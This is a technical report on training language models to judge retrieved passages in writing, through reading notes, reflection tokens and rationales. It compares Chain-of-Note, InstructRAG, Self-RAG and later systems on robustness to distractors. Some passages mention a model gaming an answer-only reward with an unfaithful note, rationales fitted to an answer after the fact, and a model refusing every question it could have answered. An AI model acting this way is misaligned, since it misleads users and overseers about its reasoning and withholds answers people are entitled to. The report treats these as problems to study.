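# Reading notes, reflection tokens and rationales: training language models to judge retrieved passages in writing

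## Retrieved passages, distractors and the idea of a written judgment

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from everything before it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model receives a question along with passages fetched from a text collection, which supply facts too recent or obscure for its training data. But the search can also return irrelevant or false passages, and these often lead the model to a wrong answer. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to prevent this by training models to write a judgment of the passages as part of their output. This written judgment can be a short note on each passage, a label from a fixed set, or a paragraph explaining which passages are useful.

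### How a RAG system answers a question

A RAG system has two parts. The retriever searches the collection, often the whole of Wikipedia, and ranks passages by how well they match the question. The generator is the language model, which receives the question and the k highest-ranked passages (the "top-k", often five or ten) and writes the answer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, give the standard formula, where x is the question, y the answer and dᵢ the i-th passage:

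p(y | x) = Σᵢ p(y | dᵢ, x) · p(dᵢ | x)

The probability of an answer is thus the average of its probabilities given each passage, weighted by the retriever's score for that passage. Most systems drop the weighting and put all k passages into a single input, so the generator has to sort good passages from bad.

Retrieved passages usually need sorting, and often none of them is a gold passage, meaning one that contains the correct answer. *InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) used five sets of test questions. The retrieved passages contained the answer for between 40.7% and 82.2% of the questions, depending on the set.

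The model also has parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can produce from training alone, without retrieved passages. This knowledge can be extensive. In the same experiments, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an openly available model, answered 80.6% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA without retrieval. Adding retrieved passages lowered the score to 76.3%. On PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and things, passages raised the same model's score from 28.9% to 63.8%.

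A small example will serve throughout. The question is when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the retriever returns three passages:

- the 1889 passage, which gives the correct year;
- the height passage, which gives only the tower's height, 330 metres;
- the 1899 passage, which wrongly gives 1899 as the opening year.

If the model answers "1889", it may have taken the year from the 1889 passage or from its parametric knowledge, since the date appears in many texts about Paris. The answer alone does not show which source it used. Researchers can ask the question again without passages, as *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) does for every item in its test. A correct answer then shows that the model could have relied on parametric knowledge, but not whether it did so when it had the passages.

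### How distractors do harm

A distractor is a retrieved passage that does not help. It may be off topic, related but uninformative like the height passage, or false like the 1899 passage. The noise ratio is the share of input passages that are distractors, here two thirds.

Some distractors mislead a model far more than others. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measures this by giving a model one unhelpful passage and telling it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is 1 minus the probability of that output, so a score near 1 means that the model almost always attempts an answer anyway. Placing a single passage that scored above 0.8 beside the gold passage lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points across seven models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Improving the search with a second ranking stage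 made the unhelpful passages near the top of the list more distracting on average, presumably because a passage that gets past a good ranking system looks a lot like an answer.

False passages are especially harmful when the model has no relevant knowledge of its own. Lai and Huang wrote three passages for each of 3,629 questions about news events: one true, one false and one lacking the answer, as in the Eiffel Tower example. In their basic prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer it believed. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 still gave the false passage's answer 42.7% of the time for events before its training cutoff and 92.0% of the time for later ones. In a test on facts about public companies, including their founding years, Havaldar and Santus also found that false text generally did more harm than irrelevant text (*When RAG Fails to Equalize*, 2026).

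Even irrelevant text can interfere with a model's answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, gave models the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured the logit of "Berlin", the raw score from which a model computes the word's probability. Adding "Computers are useful" before the sentence lowered the score by 1.1. The false statement that the capital is Munich lowered it by 2.6, while a true sentence about the capital of France raised it by 1.8. The researchers traced part of the interference to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. A model produces a written judgment through the same computation, so distractors can corrupt the judgment as well as the answer.

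A small share of hard distractors can cause more than half the accuracy loss that a large share causes. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 87.0% of questions correctly from 128,000-token inputs padded with easy distractors. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when 10% of the distractors were hard, and to 62.5% when 80% were. On these figures, a filter that cut the hard share from 80% to 10% would recover only 10 of the 24.5 percentage points lost.

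Telling a model to ignore bad passages may not be enough. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model. It scored 19.5% with no passages, 12.0% when told to answer from the passages, and 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped. That model is small and compressed, but larger ones have trouble too. Lai and Huang asked models to check silently whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or decline. With this instruction, GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers on the older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%.

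The checking probably did not cause the loss of correct answers. The prompt also told the model to put the passage ahead of its own knowledge, and a further comparison on recent events linked this priority rule to more false answers and the added check to fewer. A different prompt that warned of misleading passages and put the model's knowledge first restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced. So instructions can work, at least when the model already knows the answer.

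Letting the model write out long reasoning before it answers is not enough either. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, which work this way. On Musique, a set of questions that require several steps, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 87.3% with clean input, 85.0% with a random document added, and 37.4% with a distractor written to resemble the question's subject.

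In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) make the standard for robustness depend on what the model already knows. A model that can answer without passages should still answer correctly whatever the retriever returns, and a model that cannot should answer from a correct passage or else say that the information is missing. By this standard, a model with the right date in memory should answer "1889" even if the 1899 passage is all it gets. Refusing too readily is also a failure. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) told a small model to answer only from the supplied text and gave it true but off-topic passages. It declined every question, although it had answered 83.7% of them correctly when it was given no passages and allowed to use its own knowledge.

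### Relevance, support and usefulness

A written judgment can be about at least three different things. One is whether a passage is relevant to the question. Another is whether a passage supports a sentence the model has written, meaning that the sentence follows from the passage. A third is whether the answer is useful, meaning that it responds to what the user asked. The Eiffel Tower passages, taken one at a time, show how one of these can be true without another.

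| Passage in the input | Sentence the model writes | Passage relevant? | Sentence supported? | Answer useful? | Sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 passage | It opened in 1889. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1889 passage | It opened in 1899. | yes | no | yes | no |
| Height passage | It is 330 metres tall. | no | yes | no | yes |
| Height passage | It opened in 1889. | no | no | yes | yes |
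| 1899 passage | It opened in 1899. | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the last row, the 1899 passage is relevant, the sentence follows from it, and the answer responds to the question, yet the answer is false. A grader who knew the real date would hardly call the answer useful, but a model that knew the date would not need the passage. To catch the error, the model has to compare the passage with another one or with its parametric knowledge. Relying on support alone is also risky, because a system that rejected every unsupported sentence would discard the correct answer in the fourth row.

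This report refers repeatedly to three methods, each of which uses a different form of judgment. Chain-of-Note trains the model to write a reading note, a short text on what each passage contributes. Self-RAG, which Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses reflection tokens, special vocabulary items that label a passage or a sentence, for example as relevant or supported. InstructRAG uses a rationale, a free-text explanation of which passages help and how they lead to the answer.

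### Ways of teaching a model to write judgments

The method that needs the fewest resources is to use in-context examples. The prompt contains a few sample questions with model responses, and the model imitates the responses without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Fine-tuning does change the weights. It continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, making the desired output more probable. Wei and colleagues use the same rationales both as in-context examples and as fine-tuning data. In the second case they maximise the average of

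log p(r | q, D)

where q is the question, D the set of retrieved passages and r the rationale, which includes the answer. For the Eiffel Tower, r might explain that the 1889 passage gives the opening year, that the height passage is no help, and that the 1899 passage conflicts with the known date. The natural comparison is the direct-answer baseline: the same model, fine-tuned on the same questions and passages, with only "1889" as the target.

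In reinforcement learning the model writes its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If the score depends only on the final answer, the model can write a note praising the 1899 passage, then answer "1889", and score as well as it would with a sensible note. Lee and colleagues compared an answer-only reward with one that also gives credit for identifying the helpful information in the input.

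### Scoring the answers

Researchers score the answers in three main ways, and the choice can affect which model ranks highest. Exact match accepts an output only if it equals a reference answer after minor clean-up, such as removing capitals and punctuation. If the reference answer is "1889", the output "It opened in 1889" fails, so the rule penalises wordy models. Pandey tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions it could not answer unaided, this time supplying a gold passage. The model scored 14.6% under exact match and about 21% when partial and wordy answers also counted.

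A looser rule accepts any output that contains the answer string. Wei and colleagues use it for most of their tests. Amiraz and colleagues also use it, so "George Washington" counts as correct when the reference is "Washington". The rule also accepts outputs that deny the correct answer. Fasolino points out that "Madrid, not Paris" contains the right keyword for a question about where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rule can therefore favour models that write judgments over those that output only a single date, because a model that discusses its passages may mention the correct date, 1889, then settle on 1899 and still be marked correct.

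The remaining option is to grade the answer with another language model. Wei and colleagues add this check because string matching can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Grading models also make mistakes. In Lai and Huang's study, a second grading model agreed with the first on 92.0% of 200 sampled responses, and no human resolved the disagreements.

### Two questions about written judgments

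It is unclear whether the judgments cause the gains in robustness. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models documents that contradicted facts the models could reliably produce unaided. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, but for every model, flagging it was strongly associated with keeping the correct answer. This suggests that flagging the conflict may have helped the models do so, which would make the judgment a mediator, an intermediate step through which the passages affect the answer. But firm parametric knowledge may instead have produced both the flag and the correct answer, in which case the model would have resisted the document without writing anything.

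Training makes the effect of written judgments even harder to isolate, because exposure to distractors may teach a model to cope with them regardless of what it writes. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, irrelevant documents cut scores by 30–40%. Training on question-and-answer examples that included irrelevant text reduced the drop to 10%.

A faithful judgment correctly reports which passages influenced the answer. Suppose the model writes that it relies on the 1889 passage and then answers "1889". If the date came from memory, this is an after-the-fact judgment, fitted to an answer the model had already reached. It would still look sound to a reader, because the passage is relevant and supports the answer, and the answer is correct.

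## The case for notes and rationales: writing the judgment out filters bad passages

Chain-of-Note and InstructRAG argue that a model answers better if it first judges the retrieved passages in writing. They argue that a model that must answer at once tends to copy whatever in the passages looks like an answer, while one that has to assess the passages first picks out the useful text and answers from that.

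In 2023, Yu and colleagues listed four faults of direct answering. The model may react to surface features of the text and miss a detail of the question. It may be unable to choose between contradictory passages. It may rely on the passages even when its parametric knowledge is better. Its answer also doesn't show the user how it was reached. One of their examples is a question about the last Summer Olympics held in the United States. The retriever returned a passage on Chicago's bid for the 2016 Games and another naming the 1996 Games as the most recent. The direct-answer baseline answered 2016. The model trained on notes wrote that the first passage described a bid without giving its outcome and that the second confirmed 1996, then correctly answered 1996.

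Wei and colleagues similarly argued that fine-tuning on bare answers can teach a model to ignore distractors, but only implicitly, because the training target doesn't show which passages to ignore. A rationale does show this, and it also gives a human reader something to check.

The argument depends on the order of the output: a note that the model has already written can influence the answer that follows. With x for the question, D for the set of passages, n₁ to nₖ for the notes and y for the answer, the probability of the whole output is

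p(n₁, …, nₖ, y | x, D) = p(n₁, …, nₖ | x, D) · p(y | n₁, …, nₖ, x, D)

The last factor contains the notes, as the argument requires, but it also contains D, so the model can still copy from a passage that its notes dismiss. The amount of filtering therefore depends on how much the trained model relies on its notes rather than the passages when it writes the answer.

### How Chain-of-Note works

Chain-of-Note trains a model to write a reading note for each passage, in order, and then the answer. Yu and colleagues distinguish three cases. When a passage answers the question, the model writes this in its note and takes the answer from the passage. When the passages give only useful background, the model combines it with its parametric knowledge to infer an answer. When the passages are irrelevant and the model cannot answer from its parametric knowledge either, it responds "unknown".

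For the Eiffel Tower question, the output might look like this:

> The first passage gives 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. The second gives the tower's height, 330 metres, but no opening date. The third gives 1899, which conflicts with the first. Based on this information, the answer is 1889.

The note on the height passage is easy to write because the passage contains no date. The 1899 passage is harder because all three cases concern relevance, and this passage is as relevant as the correct one. The method has no case for a passage that answers the question incorrectly, so the model has to detect and resolve the conflict without guidance.

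To make training data, Yu and colleagues drew 10,000 questions at random from the training part of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. An OpenAI model wrote the notes and answers, following instructions and sample outputs for the three cases. People checked a small part of its output before the full run. Yu and colleagues identify the model as ChatGPT in the 2023 version of their paper and as GPT-4 in the 2024 revision, but they report the same scores for the trained model in both.

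The last rule in their note-taking instruction is that the model should answer without considering the passages if none is relevant. This teaches the model to fall back on parametric knowledge, which would be useful whether or not it wrote a note first.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, to produce the notes and the answer from the question and passages. Because the notes are much longer than the answers, they dominated the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and the answers suffered. In the 2023 version, the researchers therefore computed the loss on the notes and the answer together half the time, and on the answer alone the other half.

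The comparison included a baseline trained to answer directly and another model trained to answer without any passages. Writing notes raised the average time per question from 0.6 to 12.0 seconds. A variant that trained partly on notes but answered without them avoided this delay and was only slightly less accurate.

### Chain-of-Note at different noise ratios

Yu and colleagues tested the models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ, a set of questions drawn from Google's search suggestions. For the noise tests, they kept only questions for which the retriever had found at least one gold passage. They went down the ranked list, picking gold passages and distractors in the desired proportion. For a noise ratio of 100%, they used only the highest-ranked distractors. The table gives exact match, in percent, averaged over the three test sets.

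| Noise ratio | Direct-answer baseline | With notes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.9 | 67.7 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 63.0 | 65.7 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 61.2 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 54.5 | 57.7 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 47.7 | 7.9 |

The gain from notes stays between 2.1 and 3.2 points up to a noise ratio of 80%, then jumps to 7.9 when no gold passage is left. If notes helped by filtering out distractors, the gain should instead grow with the number of distractors.

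The gain at 0% cannot come from filtering out bad passages, because there are none. It may come from closer reading. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, the question was which language the first winner of the Jnanpith Award, an Indian literary prize, wrote in. The baseline answered the wrong question by giving the winner's name. The model with notes took the name from one passage and the language from another, and answered "Malayalam". Neither passage was bad. Even a gold passage may consist mostly of irrelevant sentences, which notes could filter out, but that is a different claim from filtering out bad passages. With only gold passages, notes added 4.1 points on Natural Questions but only 0.2 on TriviaQA.

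The jump at 100% fits the filtering view better, although here filtering means rejecting every passage. With no gold passage in the input, the model can only answer correctly from parametric knowledge. The model trained without passages scored 50.3% on these questions, so distractors lowered the direct-answer baseline's score by about 10.6 points. Notes recovered three quarters of that loss, so the model would still have done slightly better with no passages.

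Yu and colleagues' choice of questions probably makes the jump larger than it would be in ordinary use. On Natural Questions, the model without passages answered 42.9% of the questions in the noise test but only 28.8% of the full set, so it answered fewer than 10% of the questions that the noise test left out. Falling back on parametric knowledge helps when that knowledge includes the answer, as it often does for the questions in the noise test. When the retriever had really failed to find a gold passage, notes added only 2.3 points on Natural Questions, compared with 1.2 when it had found one.

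Yu and colleagues report average scores of 48.5% for the baseline and 50.5% with notes on the full test sets, using whatever passages the retriever returned. Their scores for the three individual sets instead average 50.6% and 52.5%, but the gain is about two points either way.

The distractors in these tests were passages without the answer, either ranked high in the search results or drawn at random from Wikipedia. Both models did better with the random ones, as one would expect if a passage misleads by resembling an answer. Yu and colleagues did not plant false statements like the one in the 1899 passage, so their claim that notes help a model resolve contradictions rests only on the method's design and a few examples.

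### Refusing to answer

A model that can recognise useless passages should also be better at declining questions it cannot answer. Yu and colleagues tested this on RealTimeQA, using news questions from after May 2023 that Llama 2's training data could not have included. They report that notes raised the refusal rate by 10.5 percentage points.

The 10.5-point rise in refusals, from 7.2% to 17.7%, comes from the test with random Wikipedia passages. Yu and colleagues found a smaller rise, from 6.1% to 13.0%, with retrieved distractors, which are closer to what a working system would receive. The 2024 revision repeats the 10.5 figure, but its table covers only the retrieved distractors.

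The additional refusals seem to have replaced wrong answers, since exact match on the same questions barely moved, from 15.6% to 15.7%. A model can get a few recent questions right because some answers stay the same over time. Before each response, the model wrote notes on five passages that did not contain the answer, yet it still attempted 87% of the questions. About 71% of its responses were neither refusals nor exact matches. Some of those may have been correct answers in other words, but most were probably wrong.

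### How InstructRAG works

Chain-of-Note needs a stronger model to write the notes. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues had a single model, Llama 3 8B, write InstructRAG's rationales and then learn from them.

In the first step, the model receives a question, the retrieved passages and the correct answer. Its instructions are to identify the useful passages and explain how they lead to the answer, or to explain the answer from its own knowledge if no passage fits.

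In the second step, the researchers take the answer out of the input. They fine-tune the model to write the same rationale r from the question q and passages D alone, maximising the average of log p(r | q, D). Since the model writes r one token at a time, this logarithm is a sum over tokens:

log p(r | q, D) = Σₜ log p(rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁, q, D)

The direct-answer baseline maximises log p(a | q, D), where a is the bare answer. A rationale is several sentences long and the answer takes up only a few of its tokens, so most of the training is on the explanation. Yu and colleagues had found that this imbalance harmed the answers, but Wei and colleagues report no such problem and did not correct for the imbalance. At test time the two models receive the same prompt, so they differ mainly in what they learned to write.

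For the Eiffel Tower question, with "1889" in the prompt, the model might write this rationale:

> The first passage is useful because it gives 1889 as the opening year. The second passage covers only the tower's height. The third passage gives 1899, which is a mistake because the tower was built for the World's Fair of 1889. The answer is 1889.

A model that is given the answer can easily identify the mistake. After training, it has to write such a rationale without the answer, and it can reject the 1899 passage only if it gives more weight to the first passage or draws on stored information about the World's Fair. If it does neither, it may have learned to imitate a confident correction without the knowledge needed to make one. The model also fits each training rationale to an answer it already has. At test time the rationale comes first, so it could still guide the answer, but this training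 does not reward the model for reporting which passages it used.

Wei and colleagues checked the rationales by searching each one for the correct answer. Where at least one passage contained the answer, 98% of the rationales contained it too. This is a weak test, since the prompt supplies the answer and the model only has to repeat it. The check also ignores the reasoning. In a rationale printed elsewhere in the paper, the model argues from the passages that Catherine Tishem was probably born in Antwerp, then concludes that the answer is Norwich. Norwich is the reference answer, so this rationale would pass the check.

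The share of rationales containing the correct answer falls to 89% over all training questions, including those without a useful passage. Wei and colleagues left filtering out poor rationales to future work, so their model also trained on the 11% that lacked the correct answer, while the direct-answer baseline trained only on correct answers.

### InstructRAG against direct answering

Wei and colleagues compared the two ways of training on five test sets. The two not yet described are ASQA, which has ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has questions that require combining facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting any output that contains the reference answer as correct. For ASQA, it gives a closely related score. The table also includes the same Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning, answering from the passages with a simple prompt.

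| Test set | Questions with the answer in the passages | Before fine-tuning | Direct-answer baseline | With rationales | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 68.7% | 62.3 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | 73.5% | 71.4 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 4.6 |
| Natural Questions | 68.8% | 56.8 | 56.6 | 65.7 | 9.1 |
| ASQA | 82.2% | 40.0 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 3.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 40.7% | 43.4 | 56.1 | 57.2 | 1.1 |

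Rationales beat bare answers on every set, by 4.8 points on average. This average gain is larger than Chain-of-Note's on its full test sets and was achieved without a stronger model, though the gain varies more from set to set.

But the pattern across sets does not match the filtering view particularly well. The retriever did worst on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the answer appeared in the passages for only 40.7% of the questions even though the model received ten passages instead of five. If rationales worked mainly by removing distractors, they should have helped a great deal there, but they helped less than on any other set. The sets also differ in other ways that may explain this. 2WikiMultiHopQA has by far the most training questions, about 167,000, and direct-answer training alone raised its score by almost 13 points, which may have left less for rationales to add.

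The gains were largest on PopQA and Natural Questions, but there the baseline, fine-tuned on bare answers, did slightly worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Part of the advantage may therefore reflect a fault of short-answer training. Part may also come from the scoring rule, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge favours longer outputs. The gap on Natural Questions shrank when a language model graded the answers instead.

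Their best evidence for filtering comes from varying the number of passages. A longer list is more likely to include a gold passage, but a larger share of it is distractors. As the list grew, the direct-answer baseline gained less and less or even lost accuracy, while the model with rationales kept improving. We would expect this from a model that can pick out the good passages. This result is not conclusive, because a longer list also contains more gold passages, and writing rationales may help the model combine them.

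Wei and colleagues also plotted attention from the answer back to the passages for a single question from ASQA. Attention indicates how strongly each part of the output draws on each part of the input. In the last ten layers, the attention of the model trained on rationales was concentrated on the only passage that contained the answer, more clearly than the baseline's was. One question is very little evidence, and strong attention to a passage does not prove that the passage determined the answer.

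Wei and colleagues also gave programming problems to the model they had trained on PopQA. With retrieved text in the input, it solved 64.6% at the first attempt, compared with 59.8% for Llama 3 before fine-tuning. Without retrieved text, when there were no passages to filter, it still did slightly better, 60.4% against 58.5%. The researchers noticed that the trained model wrote more comments explaining the design of its code, and they think this led to better programs. Spelling things out may therefore be useful in general, not only for handling bad passages.

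### Answering from the note alone

Chain-of-Note and InstructRAG leave the passages in the input while the model writes its answer. Some later systems remove them, so text that the judgment omits can no longer affect the answer.

*DeepNote* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this with a single running note. The model summarises the first batch of passages in a note, uses the note to write a new search query, and updates the note with the results. It then compares the updated note with the best one so far and keeps the better one. After a set number of failed updates or total rounds, it answers from the best note, without the passages.

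Most of the benefit came from the repeated searching. Results were mixed when the model wrote only one note. Wang and colleagues measured F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. With GPT-4o-mini, answering from the first note scored 54.6, against 52.2 from the raw passages. With Llama 3.1 70B, the note lowered the score from 53.6 to 51.0. The full procedure raised the scores to 64.3 and 67.2. Wang and colleagues found that the first note had a higher proportion of useful text than the passages but was much shorter, and they suggest that it sometimes left out necessary information. A note in the style of Chain-of-Note carries less of this risk, because the model can still go back to the passages.

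### Verbal-R3: comments from a second model

The Chain-of-Note and InstructRAG results come from small models of 2023 and 2024, and the methods have changed since then. In *Verbal-R3*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to judge passages. They call it a verbal reranker because it reorders search results like an ordinary reranker but also comments on them in writing.

The answering model first reasons about the question and writes a search query. The retriever fetches 15 passages. A 3-billion-parameter reranker reads each passage separately, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and writes a comment on which parts are relevant to the query and which are not. The answering model receives the comments on the three highest-scoring passages in place of the passages themselves. It then searches again or gives its answer.

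If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the comments, the answer after a single search comes from p(y | x, v₁, v₂, v₃), which no longer includes D. The full condition also includes the model's own reasoning and its query. A distractor that the reranker rejects never reaches the answering model. But the answering model cannot check a comment against its passage, and Park and colleagues warn that errors in the comments build up over repeated searches.

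False passages remain a problem for this design. The reranker scores the 1899 passage against a query about the tower's opening, without access to the other passages. The passage answers the query, so it deserves a high relevance score, and only a reranker that had learned the real date could flag the error. The answering model would then receive one comment supporting 1889 and another supporting 1899, and would have to choose between them, just like a model reading the raw text.

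Park and colleagues trained the reranker to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI. They took 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, retrieved 50 passages for each, and used the large model to write comments on all 500,000 question-passage pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 98.5% of these comments reasonable. The researchers trained the answering model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting.

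Before building the system, they tested the effect of judging passages separately from that of rewriting them. They used Search-R1, an existing 3-billion-parameter model that searches repeatedly before answering, without changing its weights. The model received either raw passages, paraphrases of them or comments on them, with the paraphrases and comments both written by GPT-OSS-120B. Average exact match on seven test sets was 38.8% with raw passages, 37.8% with paraphrases and 41.9% with comments. So stating how a passage relates to the question improved accuracy, but having a strong model paraphrase the passage did not. Neither Chain-of-Note nor InstructRAG included such a comparison.

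The comments may have had an unfair advantage over the paraphrases, however. The prompt for the comments asked the large model to fill logical gaps in the passages, so it may have passed some of its own knowledge to the small model. The comments also came with relevance scores, which the paraphrases lacked. Park and colleagues' other measurements suggest that the comments supplied few missing answers. The share of questions for which the input contained the answer rose only from 61.8% to 62.8%, while the model's success rate on those questions rose from 64.8% to 70.8%.

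The full system scored 45.4% with a 3-billion-parameter answering model, compared with 38.7% for Search-R1 at the same size. To measure the comments' contribution, Park and colleagues trained another version that used the same ranking but received the three best passages in full. They also had GPT-4.1 judge whether the input contained the crucial evidence for each question.

| System | Exact match | Questions with crucial evidence in the input | Correct when the evidence was there |
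|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with raw passages | 38.7 | 48.3 | 69.0 |
| Verbal-R3 ranking, full passages | 42.7 | 53.5 | 69.8 |
| Verbal-R3 ranking, comments | 45.4 | 52.9 | 71.6 |

About 60% of the improvement over Search-R1 came from the ranking and the new training of the answering model, without comments. The main change was that crucial evidence reached the model more often. Replacing the passages with comments added another 2.6 points. The model made better use of the evidence it had, although it received no more of it, so in this case the comments helped beyond the choice of passages.

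The size of that help varied a lot. Comments added 5.7 points on Bamboogle, a small set of questions that require several steps, but 0.7 on HotpotQA and less than one on Natural Questions. The answering model had trained on questions from the last two sets, so it may have already learned to handle raw passages on familiar kinds of question and needed the comments less. But comments also added less than one point on Musique, which was not part of the training, so this explanation is uncertain.

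The comments may help larger models less. When Park and colleagues paired the reranker with a 32-billion-parameter model, without further training, average F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.9. They did not test a larger answering model, and the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable.

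## The case for reflection tokens: the judgment should steer which answer is chosen

A model can write a sensible note about a passage and then write an answer that doesn't follow from it. Chain-of-Note and InstructRAG have no safeguard against this, because nothing outside the model checks the answer against the note. In Self-RAG, the model writes several candidate sentences and labels each one, and the decoding procedure (the program that turns the model's probabilities into text) uses the labels to choose among them. On this view, a judgment can improve the answer even if it doesn't influence the model that wrote it, as long as it is accurate enough for the program to choose well.

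### Four types of token

Ordinary decoding selects text by its probability. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added four types of reflection token to the model's vocabulary and changed decoding to take them into account.

| Token | What the model judges | Question it answers | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | the question and any text written so far | Would retrieved passages help with the next sentence? | yes, no, continue with the earlier passage |
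| IsRel | the question and one passage | Does the passage give useful information? | relevant, irrelevant |
| IsSup | the question, one passage and one sentence | Does the passage support the sentence? | fully, partially, no support or contradictory |
| IsUse | the question and the answer | Is the answer helpful? | 5 (best) to 1 |

The last three correspond to relevance, support and usefulness. None of them measures truth, and Asai and colleagues define usefulness as independent of factual correctness, so the false answer "1899" can receive the best value on all three.

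### How the model learns the tokens

Asai and colleagues first had GPT-4 label samples of existing training data, which produced about 47,000 labels. They checked 20 labels of each type by hand and agreed with 95% of those on relevance and on the need for retrieval, 90% on support and 80% on usefulness.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these labels to produce a critic, a model that only assigns reflection tokens. The critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of test examples for Retrieve, 93.5% for support, 80.2% for relevance and 73.5% for usefulness. Relevance, which has only two values, is the label that matters most for spotting distractors, and the critic's label differed from GPT-4's for about one passage in five.

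Next, the critic labelled about 146,000 pairs of instructions and responses. About 63% came from general instruction-following data and the rest from datasets that require factual knowledge. When the critic predicted that a sentence in the response would benefit from retrieval, the researchers fetched passages and had the critic judge each one. They inserted a passage that was relevant and at least partly supported the sentence, together with its labels. If no passage qualified, they inserted one at random, with its unfavourable labels.

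Finally, they fine-tuned the generator, Llama 2 in its 7B or 13B version, on the result. With x for the input, y for the response and r for the reflection tokens, training maximises the average of

log p(y, r | x)

The inserted passages do not count towards the loss, so the generator learns to respond to passages but not to write them. After training, it produces the reflection tokens itself, without the critic.

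The researchers started with existing responses and then looked for passages to go with them. A training example might pair "It opened in 1889" with a passage that the retriever found partly because it matched that sentence. The generator therefore learns to label whether a passage agrees with a sentence, not to report where the sentence came from. It also sees some good responses next to useless passages, which may teach it to ignore such passages whether or not it writes tokens.

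### How Self-RAG writes an answer

Self-RAG builds its answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model computes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the Retrieve token. If p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) exceeds a threshold, usually 0.2, the system retrieves passages, typically five or ten.
2. The model processes each passage separately. It writes a relevance token, a candidate sentence, and then tokens for support and usefulness.
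3. The decoding procedure scores the candidates and keeps the best two.
4. The model continues from these two. At the end, the system returns the sequence with the highest score.

This search over partial answers is called beam search. Each candidate is based on a single passage, so a distractor can spoil only its own candidate. But the model cannot compare two passages while it writes a sentence, so it cannot detect that the 1889 and 1899 passages conflict.

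### The score

If yₜ is the candidate sentence and d its passage, the score is

f(yₜ, d) = p(yₜ | x, d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + w₁ · s(IsRel) + w₂ · s(IsSup) + w₃ · s(IsUse)

The first term is the probability of the sentence given the question, the passage and the sentences so far. Each s is a score calculated from the probabilities of one type of token, and each w is a weight. The default weights are 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness.

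The relevance score is the probability of "relevant" divided by the combined probability of "relevant" and "irrelevant". For support, partial support counts half:

s(IsSup) = (p(fully) + 0.5 · p(partially)) / (p(fully) + p(partially) + p(no support))

The five usefulness ratings count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the usefulness score is their average, weighted by probability. A candidate likely to be rated useless therefore loses points.

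Suppose the model writes two candidates for the Eiffel Tower question. Candidate A uses the 1889 passage. Candidate B uses the height passage, which has no date, so the model fills in 1887, the year construction began. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Sentence | Sentence probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It opened in 1889. | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
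| B | It opened in 1887. | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The scores are:

A: 0.40 + 1.0 × 0.90 + 1.0 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 2.45

B: 0.70 + 1.0 × 0.60 + 1.0 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 1.90

A wins because of its support score, although B is the more probable text and has the higher usefulness score. With the support weight set to zero, B would win by 1.70 to 1.65.

A third candidate, "It opened in 1899", could be based on the 1899 passage. It could have the same token scores as A, since its passage is relevant and supports it. If the model's parametric knowledge includes the real date, the model may give this sentence a lower probability, say 0.30, and the total would be 2.35. Parametric knowledge can therefore help select the correct answer, but the token scores are not designed to do so.

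Even this influence may shrink as sentences get longer. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12. As the formula stands, the choice between long sentences depends almost entirely on the reflection tokens.

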